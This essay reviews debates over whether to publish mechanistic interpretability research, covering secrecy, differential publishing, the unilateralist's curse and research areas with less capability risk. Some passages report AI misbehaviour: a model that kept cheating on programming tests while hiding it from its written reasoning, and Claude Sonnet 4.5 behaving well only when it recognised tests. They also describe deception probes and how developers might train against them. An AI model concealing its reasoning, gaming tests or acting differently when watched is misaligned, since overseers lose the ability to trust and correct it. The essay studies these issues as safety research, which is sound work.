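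There is an exception for anything Bob already knew or later discovers independently. Without it, a stranger could stop him from mentioning even an everyday topic, such as birds, by declaring it dangerous. One commenter suggested a more gradual version, in which Bob has to keep quiet for a week if he would have found the idea himself a week later. But Bob can't know when he would have found it, and Alice's remark may steer his research towards it without his noticing, so he might sincerely believe he made the discovery alone.

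The rule protects Alice against gossip, but it doesn't stop Bob from using her idea to build a stronger model. Soares's version of closure also forbids this, which makes it harder to decide who can join. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that most interpretability researchers had made no such promise, and that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of such research, was trying to advance capabilities. The commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help. Another commenter thought the team probably had almost complete freedom to choose its research. Either way, a company that hides a finding from competitors but uses it in its own models breaks the promise Soares asks for.

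### MIRI's closed research programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already tried keeping most of its research secret. Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, explained in its *2018 Update* (2018) that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. MIRI was looking for new ways to build AI that would be transparent from the start. This was not interpretability in the usual sense, but it raised the same question about publication.

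Soares said that a successful theory of alignment might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and a safety theory like it would be best shared as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to discovering the methods that can recognise a picture of a cat, though it can't do so by itself. MIRI saw no reliable way to tell beforehand which kind of theory it would have, because the ideas that follow from an insight may take five or ten years to appear. It concluded that it should delay publication, possibly for a very long time.

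Soares also thought that secrecy would help people think. Many MIRI researchers worried so much about accidentally advancing capabilities that they shied away from new ideas. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, researchers reported thinking more freely and having wider-ranging discussions. This is an argument for closure, but the evidence consists of reports from people who already worried about capabilities, including Soares. It doesn't include a comparison of what they produced with and without secrecy. Secrecy would help a researcher like Nanda less, since he doesn't hold back anyway.

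MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, get less feedback from outsiders, lose the chance to speed up other people's work, and have less to show donors. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Soares wasn't very worried about failing to speed up others, because he thought MIRI's early ideas were of little use to them. He compared these ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

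Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left.

Soares didn't blame secrecy for the failure, and research of this kind often fails when done openly too. But secrecy makes the failure harder to learn from. If the theory was flawed, an outside reader might have noticed sooner, and MIRI's public account was too general to show other researchers which mistakes to avoid. Funding was less of a problem than MIRI had feared. It received over $6 million in 2020, most of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and did without a formal winter fundraiser.

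The case for secrecy also depends on whether dangerous AI still requires new ideas. In 2018 Soares accepted that if deep learning was already close to producing it, MIRI's theories were unlikely to influence capability research in time. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that recent language models had made some of its staff think it more plausible that world-destroying AI could be built with few or no further algorithmic advances. By then MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. If the remaining obstacles are mostly money and hardware, hiding insights would do little to delay dangerous AI. Interpretability is a partial exception, because researchers study the networks that companies are already building, so a company could apply a finding quickly.

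### Rediscovery and discouraged researchers

Secrecy delays others only until they find the same thing themselves. Suppose 50 outside teams each have a 2% chance per year of making a discovery that a closed group has hidden. The chance that at least one of them makes it within a year is 64%, and the expected delay is about a year. If only five teams are looking, the chance falls to about 10% and the expected delay rises to roughly ten years. Secrecy is therefore most useful for an unusual idea that few people are looking for, and much less useful for the obvious next step in a popular line of research. It delays safety researchers outside the group by the same amount, and they may waste some of that time repeating work the group has already done. MIRI listed rediscovery as a reason against long delays but gave no examples of how quickly it happens.

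A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post guessed that publication norms could change the speed of capability progress by about 10%, which might raise or lower the risk of human extinction by 0.1% to 1%, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. The other person in the exchange agreed that the effect on capabilities could be substantial, but he expected a substantial effect on interpretability too and thought the suggested norms would make extinction more likely overall. Neither had data, so the disagreement rests on how much the field's progress depends on outsiders.

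Worry about speeding up capabilities can keep people from starting work at all. In October 2023, a LessWrong post appeared titled "I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines". Probably few researchers have given up that much, but the MIRI staff who shied away from their own ideas had a milder form of the problem. A closed group can relieve its members of this worry, while independent researchers may hear the same warnings about dangerous findings without having anyone to consult. One reader of Hobbhahn and Chan's post had an interpretability paper almost ready and found it hard to say whether it was risky. He leaned towards publishing, but offered to send it to their private circle first if they gave him a link.

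## Deciding project by project how widely to publish

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan see no general answer and recommend deciding separately for each project, based on how much the work would help alignment compared with how much it would help capabilities. They propose "differential publishing", which means sharing work first with a few trusted people and organisations if it might greatly advance capabilities, and with everyone if it probably wouldn't.

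### The ladder of release

Hobbhahn and Chan put the ways of publishing in order of rising effort and readership:

1. A private document goes to a small circle of people who the authors think will benefit from it and keep it confidential. Newcomers to the field usually aren't in this circle.
2. Anyone can read a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment research. These sites probably have a higher proportion of readers who care about alignment than any other public venue.
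3. A paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, can earn recognition from academics, who usually don't count blog posts as research.
4. A paper at a top conference brings its authors a reputation among academics, and its readers are probably more numerous and more varied than a forum's.

A team can share a finding more widely later but can't take it back once it's out, so starting with a small audience lets the team decide on wider release later, though this delays publication somewhat.

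A popular Twitter thread can bring a finding to more readers than its place of publication normally would. Nanda had studied grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. After a thread about this work went viral, the work circulated widely among academic interpretability researchers. Any reader of a public post can write such a thread, so authors have little control over how far a post spreads. A team that wouldn't present a finding at a conference therefore has little reason to feel safe posting it on a forum. Nanda worried more about reaching too few people. He tentatively thought that interpretability researchers put too little of their work into conference papers, though perhaps too much into blog posts.

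### Hobbhahn and Chan's advice

They advise caution by default. They imagine a researcher who excitedly posts a basic insight into neural networks and learns too late that a company called BrainMind is using it to make its models more capable. Hobbhahn went on to co-found Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Apollo starts every new project at its most private level, and anyone who wants to lower that level has to justify the change.

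Authors should also decide whom they want to reach. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems, and a private document or forum post may be enough to reach them. The other benefits of a large audience are vaguer, such as growing the field, or personal, such as citations that help an academic career.

Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest to publish, because these can change how people design or train networks. Methods for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, seem less risky to them, and further evidence for an earlier finding carries very little risk in their view. They suggest that anyone who is unsure should ask someone more senior, and that beginners without a mentor shouldn't worry much about a first project.

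### Three invented projects

The three projects below are illustrations. Hobbhahn and Chan rated only the general types of research, so the details and decisions are hypothetical.

**Another circuit of a known kind.** A team finds the circuit that a small language model uses to decide whether a sentence needs a question mark. Researchers have already described several similar circuits. The model can do this task without the finding, which doesn't suggest a more efficient way to do it either. The team publishes the paper, data and code as widely as it can, so that others can check the result and reuse the code. *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* also rates such narrow studies as unlikely to help capabilities, but warns that improvements to general techniques can have unforeseen uses. If the team invented a new technique, it should assess that separately. The circuit's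 familiarity also matters, because the induction head work described a circuit too, and designers of new architectures later drew on it.

**A probe for deception.** Another team trains a probe to detect when a model is lying and tests it on 1,000 scenarios. Knowing that a model is lying doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one. The greater danger is that a developer will train a model to pass the published test, so Hobbhahn and Chan want researchers to keep some safety tests in reserve. The team publishes its method, the probe and 700 of the scenarios so that any company can use them. It gives a few outside evaluators the other 300 scenarios and a second probe trained on different examples. If a later model never sets off the public probe but often sets off the private one, the evaluators can suspect that its developer trained against the published test.

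A third team develops a theory of superposition, which explains how transformers store overlapping features. The theory could help researchers read the features anywhere in a network. It also suggests an architecture that needs a tenth of the compute, about the saving that Hobbhahn and Chan imagine from such a breakthrough. The team posts nothing online and sends a private document to five people: two who can check the theory, two who build safety tools, and one who knows enough about architectures to judge whether the saving is real.

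If the reviewers find that the apparent efficiency gain was an error, the team can publish the theory. If the gain looks real, the team can try to release the safety benefit without the theory. Hobbhahn and Chan think a method for splitting activations into features is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers. The team might therefore publish software that lists a model's features and withhold the explanation of why it works. This helps only if readers can't work out the theory from the software. However, the surest way to check the efficiency gain is to build the more efficient architecture, which is capability research.

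Publishing everything can be argued for even if the saving is real. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that more efficient, more interpretable models might be better than models made powerful by size and trial and error. But they expect that developers would soon modify the new architecture by trial and error and make it less interpretable again. The decision would be much easier if the architecture were easier to interpret but performed worse. Casper thinks publishing that kind of research may be especially important.

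### Heavy-tailed effects

Hobbhahn and Chan believe that the effects of research are heavy-tailed, meaning that most findings change very little and a few change a great deal. They cite the paper that introduced the transformer as a finding with enormous consequences. If 99 papers each brought powerful AI forward by an hour and one brought it forward by a year, that one paper would account for about 99% of the total effect. A team that misjudged only that one would have avoided almost none of the harm.

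A record of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that one in 50 of her papers is dangerous and a 50% chance that none are. Even if one in 50 is dangerous, she has a 90% chance of publishing five in a row without harm, so five harmless papers lower the probability that one in 50 is dangerous only from 50% to 47%. At that rate, she would need to publish about 150 papers to have a 95% chance of publishing a dangerous one. Hobbhahn and Chan add that five minor papers show little about a major one, because it is a different kind of publication.

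The benefits are heavy-tailed too, and Hobbhahn and Chan admit that this makes the argument hard to apply. The superposition theory might be the team's most dangerous result and also its most useful one for safety. The argument still implies that reviewers should spend most of their time on the few foundational results, if they can identify them, because reading every paper about another circuit would mostly be wasted effort.

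Some commenters doubted that one person's publications could matter much. Another had offered the example of Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist whom a number of deep-learning researchers named as an influence, though he didn't seem to be trying to advance capabilities. A sceptic replied that Gwern probably didn't account for even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities. The response was that almost nobody does, since in a field with tens of thousands of researchers, someone responsible for 0.1% of progress would already be an extreme outlier.

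### The unilateralist's curse

A team can keep a dangerous finding private and still see it published, because another team may have made the same discovery and judged it differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on personal judgment, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny.

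Suppose that *N* groups hold a harmful result, and that each has an independent chance *p* of mistaking it for a beneficial one and publishing it. The chance that it gets out is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If ten groups decide independently and each has a 10% chance of wrongly choosing to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With 20 groups it is about 88%. Ordinary errors of judgment are enough to produce this result, even if no group is selfish or biased towards publishing.

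Sharing the decision changes these figures greatly. The table below compares five rules for the ten groups, assuming that each group also has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless result for a harmful one and that outside advisers are just as reliable as the groups.

| Rule for publishing | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that a harmless result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish alone | 65% | practically zero |
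| Each group needs its own adviser's agreement | 10% | practically zero |
| One group decides for all ten | 10% | 10% |
| At least six groups must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten groups must agree | practically zero | 65% |

A majority vote works well because six groups would have to make the same mistake for it to go wrong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that requiring unanimity reverses the problem, since the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree to publication has this weakness.

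Votes are difficult to arrange, though, because a group may not know who else has the result, and asking around could reveal it. A group can follow Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to consult someone senior without finding the others. In the table, this step alone cuts the risk from 65% to 10%, because a group and its adviser must both be wrong before anything harmful gets out. A group of scientific journals set a precedent for this kind of review in the early 2000s. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, the journals agreed to screen papers for possible misuse and seek outside advice on risky ones.

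All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. A commenter under *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* described a population in which most people take their opinions from the same guru, so the majority view is one person's. Interpretability researchers who worry about publication also tend to read the same forums. If all ten groups and their advisers would make the same mistake, the chance that a harmful result gets out is 10% under every rule in the table. A team therefore gains more from a reviewer who thinks differently than from several who agree with it.

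Groups that can't communicate can still each set a higher standard for publishing. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, two groups do best if each publishes only when its estimate of the value of publishing is more than about half the size of its typical error. With four groups, the estimate should exceed the size of a typical error.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains why a careful group would hold back without anyone telling it to. Its decision matters only if no other group publishes, and the others' silence suggests they thought the result was harmful. But if every group always stayed silent, their silence would not be evidence of harm, so a group with a favourable impression should still publish some of the time. If there are 15 groups whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a group with a favourable impression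 should publish about 15% of the time. A harmful result then gets out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every group follows its first impression. Talking to each other works much better, since a majority vote would reduce the chance of releasing a harmful result to about 2%.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done great good, and that a general habit of deferring to others would slow progress everywhere. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that modern scientists, who win prizes for originality, may now have little holding them back. The essay recommends that people who want restraint argue from specific harms, which they can do with Hobbhahn and Chan's method. The team with the superposition theory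 can name the cheaper architecture it is worried about, but a team that is only uneasy about its new circuit has no such reason to wait.

### Who gets to see private work

Private circulation favours people who already know the right colleagues. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* found no existing system for sharing sensitive alignment work, only informal networks that are hard to expand safely. The reader who offered to send Hobbhahn and Chan his paper if they gave him a link had no obvious way into such a network. Even their public post partly assumed that readers knew people in the field. When a reader asked who "Richard" was, the reply was that alignment didn't have that many Richards and it probably wouldn't be hard to find out.

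The problem may be growing, since Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research shifting from universities to AI companies and better-funded non-profits. If the trusted circle is mostly employees of these companies, a private document about a cheaper architecture goes first to the people best placed to build it. Casper thinks only people who have given up any potential windfall should work on risky projects. A team could extend this idea to reviewers and prefer those with no stake in an AI company, though this would exclude many of the people who understand the work best.

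Hobbhahn and Chan would publish most work widely, so outsiders would miss only a few results. But if effects are heavy-tailed, those few may include the ones most important for safety. Differential publishing reduces this loss if wider release follows private circulation. A team could set a date for reconsidering whether to release each withheld result.

### Whether this is just "do not advance capabilities"

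One commenter agreed that researchers should probably hold back an interpretability result if they strongly suspect it advances capabilities, but saw this as following from a general principle, "maybe don't advance capabilities", that has nothing to do with interpretability in particular. Casper similarly noted that any basic research into how machine learning works could raise the same worries.

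An architecture that needs a tenth of the compute is equally dangerous whether its inventors were studying superposition or trying to save money. But Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal also weighs the benefit to safety, so it leads to different decisions from a simple rule against advancing capabilities. If a finding would save capability researchers a month and safety researchers two years, the simple rule would forbid publication, while Hobbhahn and Chan would probably favour it. Their proposal also gives a team options between publishing a dangerous result and withholding it, such as showing it to five people who can use it for safety.

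Hobbhahn and Chan's proposal is least definite about the results that matter most. It doesn't say how much help to alignment makes up for a given amount of help to capabilities, so two careful teams could follow it and make opposite decisions about the same theory. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If so, a team may be unable to separate a foundational result's effects on alignment from its effects on capabilities, though it could still publish another question-mark circuit without much thought.

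## Choosing research areas with less capability risk

Neel Nanda and Stephen Casper care more about which projects researchers take on than about how they release the results, because a team that never designs a more efficient architecture doesn't have to decide what to do with it.

### Work that is too risky to publish

Nanda argues in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher would probably have done better to work on something that more clearly helps alignment. One reason to agree is that a secret result helps few people. If 200 researchers could use a finding but the team tells only five, it must help each of those five 40 times as much to do as much good as a published finding that helps all 200. A team might still choose the secret project if those five people would have made most of the use of the finding anyway,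 or if some safety problem can't be solved without it.

Nanda judges interpretability work by whether it is true and teaches him something about models, and he would be sad to see a field where people gain status by making models better. Such standards can influence which topics students choose long before there is a result to publish or withhold.

He expects a real understanding of networks to help both alignment and capabilities, so he doesn't want researchers to avoid everything that helps capabilities. Instead, he asks which directions help capabilities much more than alignment. For example, he would like people to try using interpretability in reinforcement learning from human feedback, although he expects this to improve capabilities too. Trying it would show whether it makes models easier to steer or only makes their failures subtler.

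Casper is more cautious. He sees some reasons to do risky work, such as helping the more careful developers stay competitive, but other people can misuse or copy the results. He would often choose work that is more reliably good. He also points out that many methods for making a network easier to interpret, such as dividing it into modules with separate jobs or forcing its information through a narrow bottleneck, make it worse at its task. A developer who only wants a stronger model has little use for such methods, so working on them carries little capability risk, but companies also have little reason to adopt them. Hobbhahn and Chan mention a partial exception, an Anthropic design called SoLU, which made a network somewhat easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance.

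The research organisation Convergence Analysis offered similar advice in *The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research*. A worried researcher can move to an area of AI safety that has no use for capabilities, choose a safer topic within interpretability, or continue carefully. If safety researchers leave interpretability, commercial researchers may continue it less cautiously, but Convergence Analysis suspects the departures would make little difference because commercial researchers already greatly outnumber safety researchers.

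### Detecting and auditing

Hobbhahn and Chan think probes and other detection methods are fairly safe because they rarely change how people build networks. However, developers can train against these methods. Nanda told Wiblin that a model trained to keep a deception probe quiet might stop deceiving, or might learn to represent deception in a form that is harder to study. He described a similar outcome in an OpenAI experiment, where researchers trained a model to keep any mention of cheating out of its written reasoning. The model kept cheating on programming tests but stopped writing about it. This makes the model harder to oversee but no more capable, so detection research can do harm even when it poses little capability risk.

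An audit for deception goes further than a probe because the auditors also want to know why the model misbehaves. This usually tells them about one model's faults, which is little help in designing another. But some of what auditors study is useful to the model itself. One commenter worried about research into situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. If researchers work out when models have this knowledge, a developer could use that to give models more of it. Another commenter doubted that mechanistic interpretability added much to this danger, since situational awareness is easier to study by watching how models behave. The first replied that interpretability work might still inspire capabilities research, as the induction head research had inspired H3.

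### Values, plans and self-explanation

Convergence Analysis thinks it is much safer to find out what an AI system values than how it plans, because developers can use knowledge of how it plans to make it plan better. Suppose a company has a model that schedules deliveries. If researchers discover that the model values only speed, the company learns that it shouldn't trust the model near a school. But a competitor could build a better scheduler if the researchers discover how the model compares thousands of routes so quickly.

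Research into a network's values may be hard to separate from research into its skill. A chess program's formula for scoring positions defines what the program aims for and also accounts for much of its strength. A researcher who recovered that formula from a network would learn about both the network's values and its skill.

Convergence Analysis also distinguishes between explaining a model to people and explaining it to an AI system. A system that understood its own workings could more easily improve itself. In 2023, researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. If a later model could explain its own neurons and also write code, it might be able to redesign itself faster than people could follow.

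### Circuits and superposition

Hobbhahn and Chan rank finding more circuits of a known kind among the safest research. Nanda said in 2023 that he would be pretty surprised if his work on grokking, which reverse-engineered how a small network does modular addition, turned out to be directly useful for capabilities. Two years later he told Wiblin that interpreting small algorithmic tasks like this was no longer very productive. A topic can carry little capability risk because its results have few uses, in which case it may not help safety either.

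Superposition is harder to classify. Nanda thought a better understanding of it was worth some help to capabilities, but a commenter in the September 2023 discussion of H3 expected a solution to do more harm than good. The commenter thought the benefits to alignment would come early, so a solution would look better if very powerful AI was close and worse if capability researchers had many years to build on it. The main attempt at a solution, the sparse autoencoder, has so far disappointed some people who hoped to use it for safety.

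### Training, architecture and search

Discoveries about how networks learn can be especially valuable to developers because they may apply to every model anyone trains. Convergence Analysis gives the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla research, which found a better rule for how large a model should be for a given amount of compute and used it to train a model that outperformed its competitors. Chinchilla was a study of scaling, but an interpretability researcher who worked out why some features take so long to learn might also find a way to speed up training. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought this was unlikely to happen by accident, because improving training is difficult even for the many people already trying to do it, and someone who isn't trying probably won't succeed.

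The clearest precedent for concern is the induction head work, which analyzed architectures, but some knowledge of this kind goes out of date. A commenter said that earlier interpretability work on recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, hardly helps capabilities now that developers use transformers. Another replied that the basic lessons carry over. Researchers who studied image networks found that simple features, such as edges, feed into more complex ones, and people now describe language models in much the same terms.

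Researchers disagree most about the search for optimisation processes inside networks. A network might learn a general procedure that considers several actions, predicts their results and picks the one that best serves some goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed finding this procedure and replacing its goal with a better one. If such a procedure exists and stores its goal separately, this might solve much of the problem of steering a powerful AI. But whoever finds the procedure could also copy it into other systems or make it search faster. The commenter who worried about superposition thought that the capability gains could outweigh even these large benefits, but accepted that alignment might require the research and wanted its results to go only to alignment teams at AI companies and a trusted group outside them. If alignment does require research in a dangerous area, researchers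 can't avoid the risk by choosing a safer one, and they still face the problem of keeping their results secret.

### Classifications that conflict

All these rankings are based mostly on whether a finding would help someone build a stronger network, while other rules of thumb from 2023 are based on whether it gives people more control. Under these rules, research is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of a model's thinking without a reliable way to change it, or if it makes powerful models cheaper to train. It is less dangerous if it comes with a way to steer the model, or if it improves the safety of a model people rely on while making that model somewhat less powerful.

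The two approaches agree about cheaper training but lead to opposite conclusions about probes. A probe that detects lying is low-risk by Hobbhahn and Chan's standard, but it looks dangerous under the control test because it gives developers a clearer picture of the model without a way to change it. The worry is that developers will fix the problems they can see, trust the model more, and leave deeper problems alone. But a developer who can detect lying can also refuse to release the model, which is a form of control that the test seems to leave out.

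Steering methods that make a model do what its developer wants clearly help with control, but they also make the model more useful. This is why Nanda expects interpretability-assisted training to raise capabilities. Wentworth's proposal also does well on control, but its drawback is that competitors might learn from it.

Convergence Analysis was undecided about research on symbol grounding, or how a system's internal symbols come to stand for things in the world. An answer might let people specify human values more reliably, or it might remove a limit on what AI can do. One reader thought the case was less ambiguous, because a more capable system whose concepts people could identify might be easier to control than a weaker one nobody understood.

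The risk also depends on which model researchers study. Work on toy networks is harmless, but these networks may be too simple for researchers to learn anything from them about dangerous models. Researchers can learn more from the newest models, but a discovery about one of them is also more likely to show its owner how to improve it. If Lucius Bushnaq is right that deep understanding helps safety and capabilities about equally, no ranking of topics will identify a safe way to get the most important results.

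### Targeted and ambitious interpretability

The commenter who worried about superposition and search argued for choosing narrow topics in general, because capability improvements are easier to find than alignment improvements and more people are looking for them. A team that explores without a particular safety question will therefore mostly find things that help capabilities. Suppose 90 of the 100 discoveries within easy reach would help capabilities and the other ten would help alignment. A team that explores freely and makes 20 of them will find, on average, 18 that help capabilities and two that help alignment. A team that studies only the values of models might make only five discoveries, but four of them might help alignment.

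The evidence for this was a comparison of two research programmes. Anthropic had studied transformers and their training in general, and the designers of new architectures had used the results. Researchers working on shard theory, an account of how values form during training, had concentrated on values and produced a method called activation addition. To use it, a researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "I love this" and "I hate this", and records the network's activations for each at the same layer. While the network works on some other text, the researcher changes the activations *x* at that layer to

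*x* + *c*(*a*₊ − *a*₋)

where *a*₊ and *a*₋ are the recorded activations and *c* sets the strength of the change. The network's answer then becomes more loving, or more hateful if *c* is negative. The commenter liked the method because it gives direct evidence about which fears about AI are realistic, and because it could make models easier to audit.

Two programmes are a very small sample, and another participant pointed out that a similar method had a different origin. That method computes the direction from many examples instead of one pair, and its inventors were reportedly inspired by research, not particularly related to safety, on a network that plays the board game Othello.

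A defender of ambitious interpretability thought the comparison was unfair. Most researchers in the field were trying to understand models thoroughly, not to fix a specific problem in current systems, so a lack of new alignment methods didn't show that they were failing. The defender said a critic should argue that thorough understanding is impossible, that current work isn't leading to it, or that it would be useless. The defender conceded that someone who wants to solve a particular problem, such as deception, should work on it directly. The first commenter replied that targeted work could still be ambitious and theoretical, as long as any uses it has will be for alignment. A team that explores more widely can publish only the results that bear on its safety question.

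Another participant questioned the first step of the argument, saying that if capabilities are easier because there are many ways to improve them, one more way may not matter. For example, if researchers had a hundred methods for making training cheaper but no reliable test for deception, the first such test would help far more than another training method. The participant didn't claim to know whether AI research is in this position.

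The same participant also argued that targeted research solves the problems it targets, perhaps faster and more cheaply, but that ambitious research is more likely to help with problems nobody knew they had. For example, a probe for lying won't catch a model that says nothing false but steers its users away from awkward questions, and nobody will build a probe for that behaviour without first thinking of it. The reply is partly persuasive, since a very capable AI may well misbehave in ways its overseers didn't foresee. But it doesn't show that a general understanding of networks will arrive in time to reveal such misbehaviour, or that capability researchers won't use that understanding first.

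### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had largely given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's turn to practical safety problems that researchers can test on current models. The team's stated reason was usefulness. It was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and act on their own. The team did not cite capability risk as a reason. It denied that it was trying to prove its worth to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term benefits.

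Sparse autoencoders are its main example. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to turn any set of activations into features that people could understand. It measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could rebuild the activations. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say what a given error meant for safety. They learned more from practical tests. They had expected probes built on the autoencoders' features to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Attempts to use the features to remove knowledge from models also went poorly. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had been looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person. The team cut back its research on autoencoders because they didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's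 effort.

This record partly supports both sides of the 2023 argument. A general tool did best at finding things researchers did not expect, as the defender of ambitious research would hope. But Google DeepMind found that when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, collecting examples of it and using a simpler method worked better.

Google DeepMind's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers took the difference in activations between one pair of prompts, much as in activation addition, and subtracted it to make the model less aware that it was in a test. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The subtraction itself may have caused some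 of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this important to check but doesn't believe it happened here.

In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's team lists the research it now considers promising. The team wants to work out whether a model that does something harmful was scheming or merely confused. It also wants to build probes that monitor for dangerous behaviour, which need little extra computation because they reuse calculations the model has already made, and to compare models before and after training to see what a safety technique changed. Most of this work would count as fairly safe under the 2023 rankings, so the team moved closer to the areas that cautious researchers had recommended, even though its reason for moving was usefulness.

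Google DeepMind wants to use a model's internals to guide its training, and to automate interpretability with AI systems that study other AI systems. Convergence Analysis had singled out automated interpretability as especially dangerous. DeepMind's researchers want to start now so that interpretability can keep up if AI speeds up the rest of AI research. The drawbacks they mention for guiding training do not concern capability risk: developers would have to change their systems a great deal, and better training data might work just as well.

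One project the team supervised shows how practical research can be relevant to capabilities. The researchers studied what reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, learn that ordinary language models lack. They had an ordinary model write the solution and used a reasoning model only to decide when to stop and reconsider. According to Google DeepMind, this recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The ordinary model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. This finding helps people understand reasoning models, and it might also interest people who want to train better ones.

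### Responses to the change

Some readers thought Google DeepMind was giving up too much. One argued that the most important scientific discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted the uses of a theory of mechanics before he had one. This reader thought the team's aim of finding out within two weeks whether a direction is working would rule out such research. Google DeepMind replied that a team can decide to continue after two weeks, and that some of the field should still follow its curiosity. Another reader raised a concern missing from the announcement, that curiosity had also driven most of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers. This reader therefore hesitated to encourage more of it, even among people who work on safety.

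Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defended the attempt to understand networks fully. He wrote that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe networks more faithfully, and that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. A commenter on the essay objected that full human understanding looks unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI models take in much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both sides, credits practical work with staying close to how models behave but holds that each approach misses something important. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and better scores will end up pursuing only the scores. Nanda had a similar fear in 2023, when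 he hoped the field would never admire people mainly for making a number go up. His team's answer is to choose tasks that represent real safety problems and to keep checking whether they still do.

The practical approach probably still involves only a minority of the field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it, while Nanda puts the whole field at a couple of hundred people. Google DeepMind has advertised jobs on a new applied interpretability team, which would use models' internals to make its released products safer.

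Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has moved toward work that would count as riskier under the 2023 rankings. It wants to use interpretability to steer how models learn, which it calls intentional design. The company believes this could completely change how people build AI, and says it is planning how to do this work responsibly.

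## Whether interpretability findings have led to better architectures

Researchers who argue that interpretability has already sped up capabilities nearly always point to one chain of papers. It starts with Anthropic's 2022 work on induction heads and continues through the architectures H3, Hyena and Mamba. James Payor had part of this chain in mind when he argued that Anthropic's circuits work should have stayed private. How strongly the chain supports his argument depends on how much interpretability influenced the designs and whether anyone uses them in large models.

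### What Anthropic found

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts. They measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

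An induction head is an attention head, a unit that carries out attention, and it relies on another head in an earlier layer. The earlier head gives each token information about the token before it. The induction head uses this information to find a token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. In the "Marta Kowalski" example, "Kowalski" carries the information that "Marta" came before it, so when "Marta" returns, the induction head can find "Kowalski" and copy it.

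The team studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Early in training, a measure of in-context learning jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same short period. Models with a single layer, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model was better after the change at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because until then "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs".

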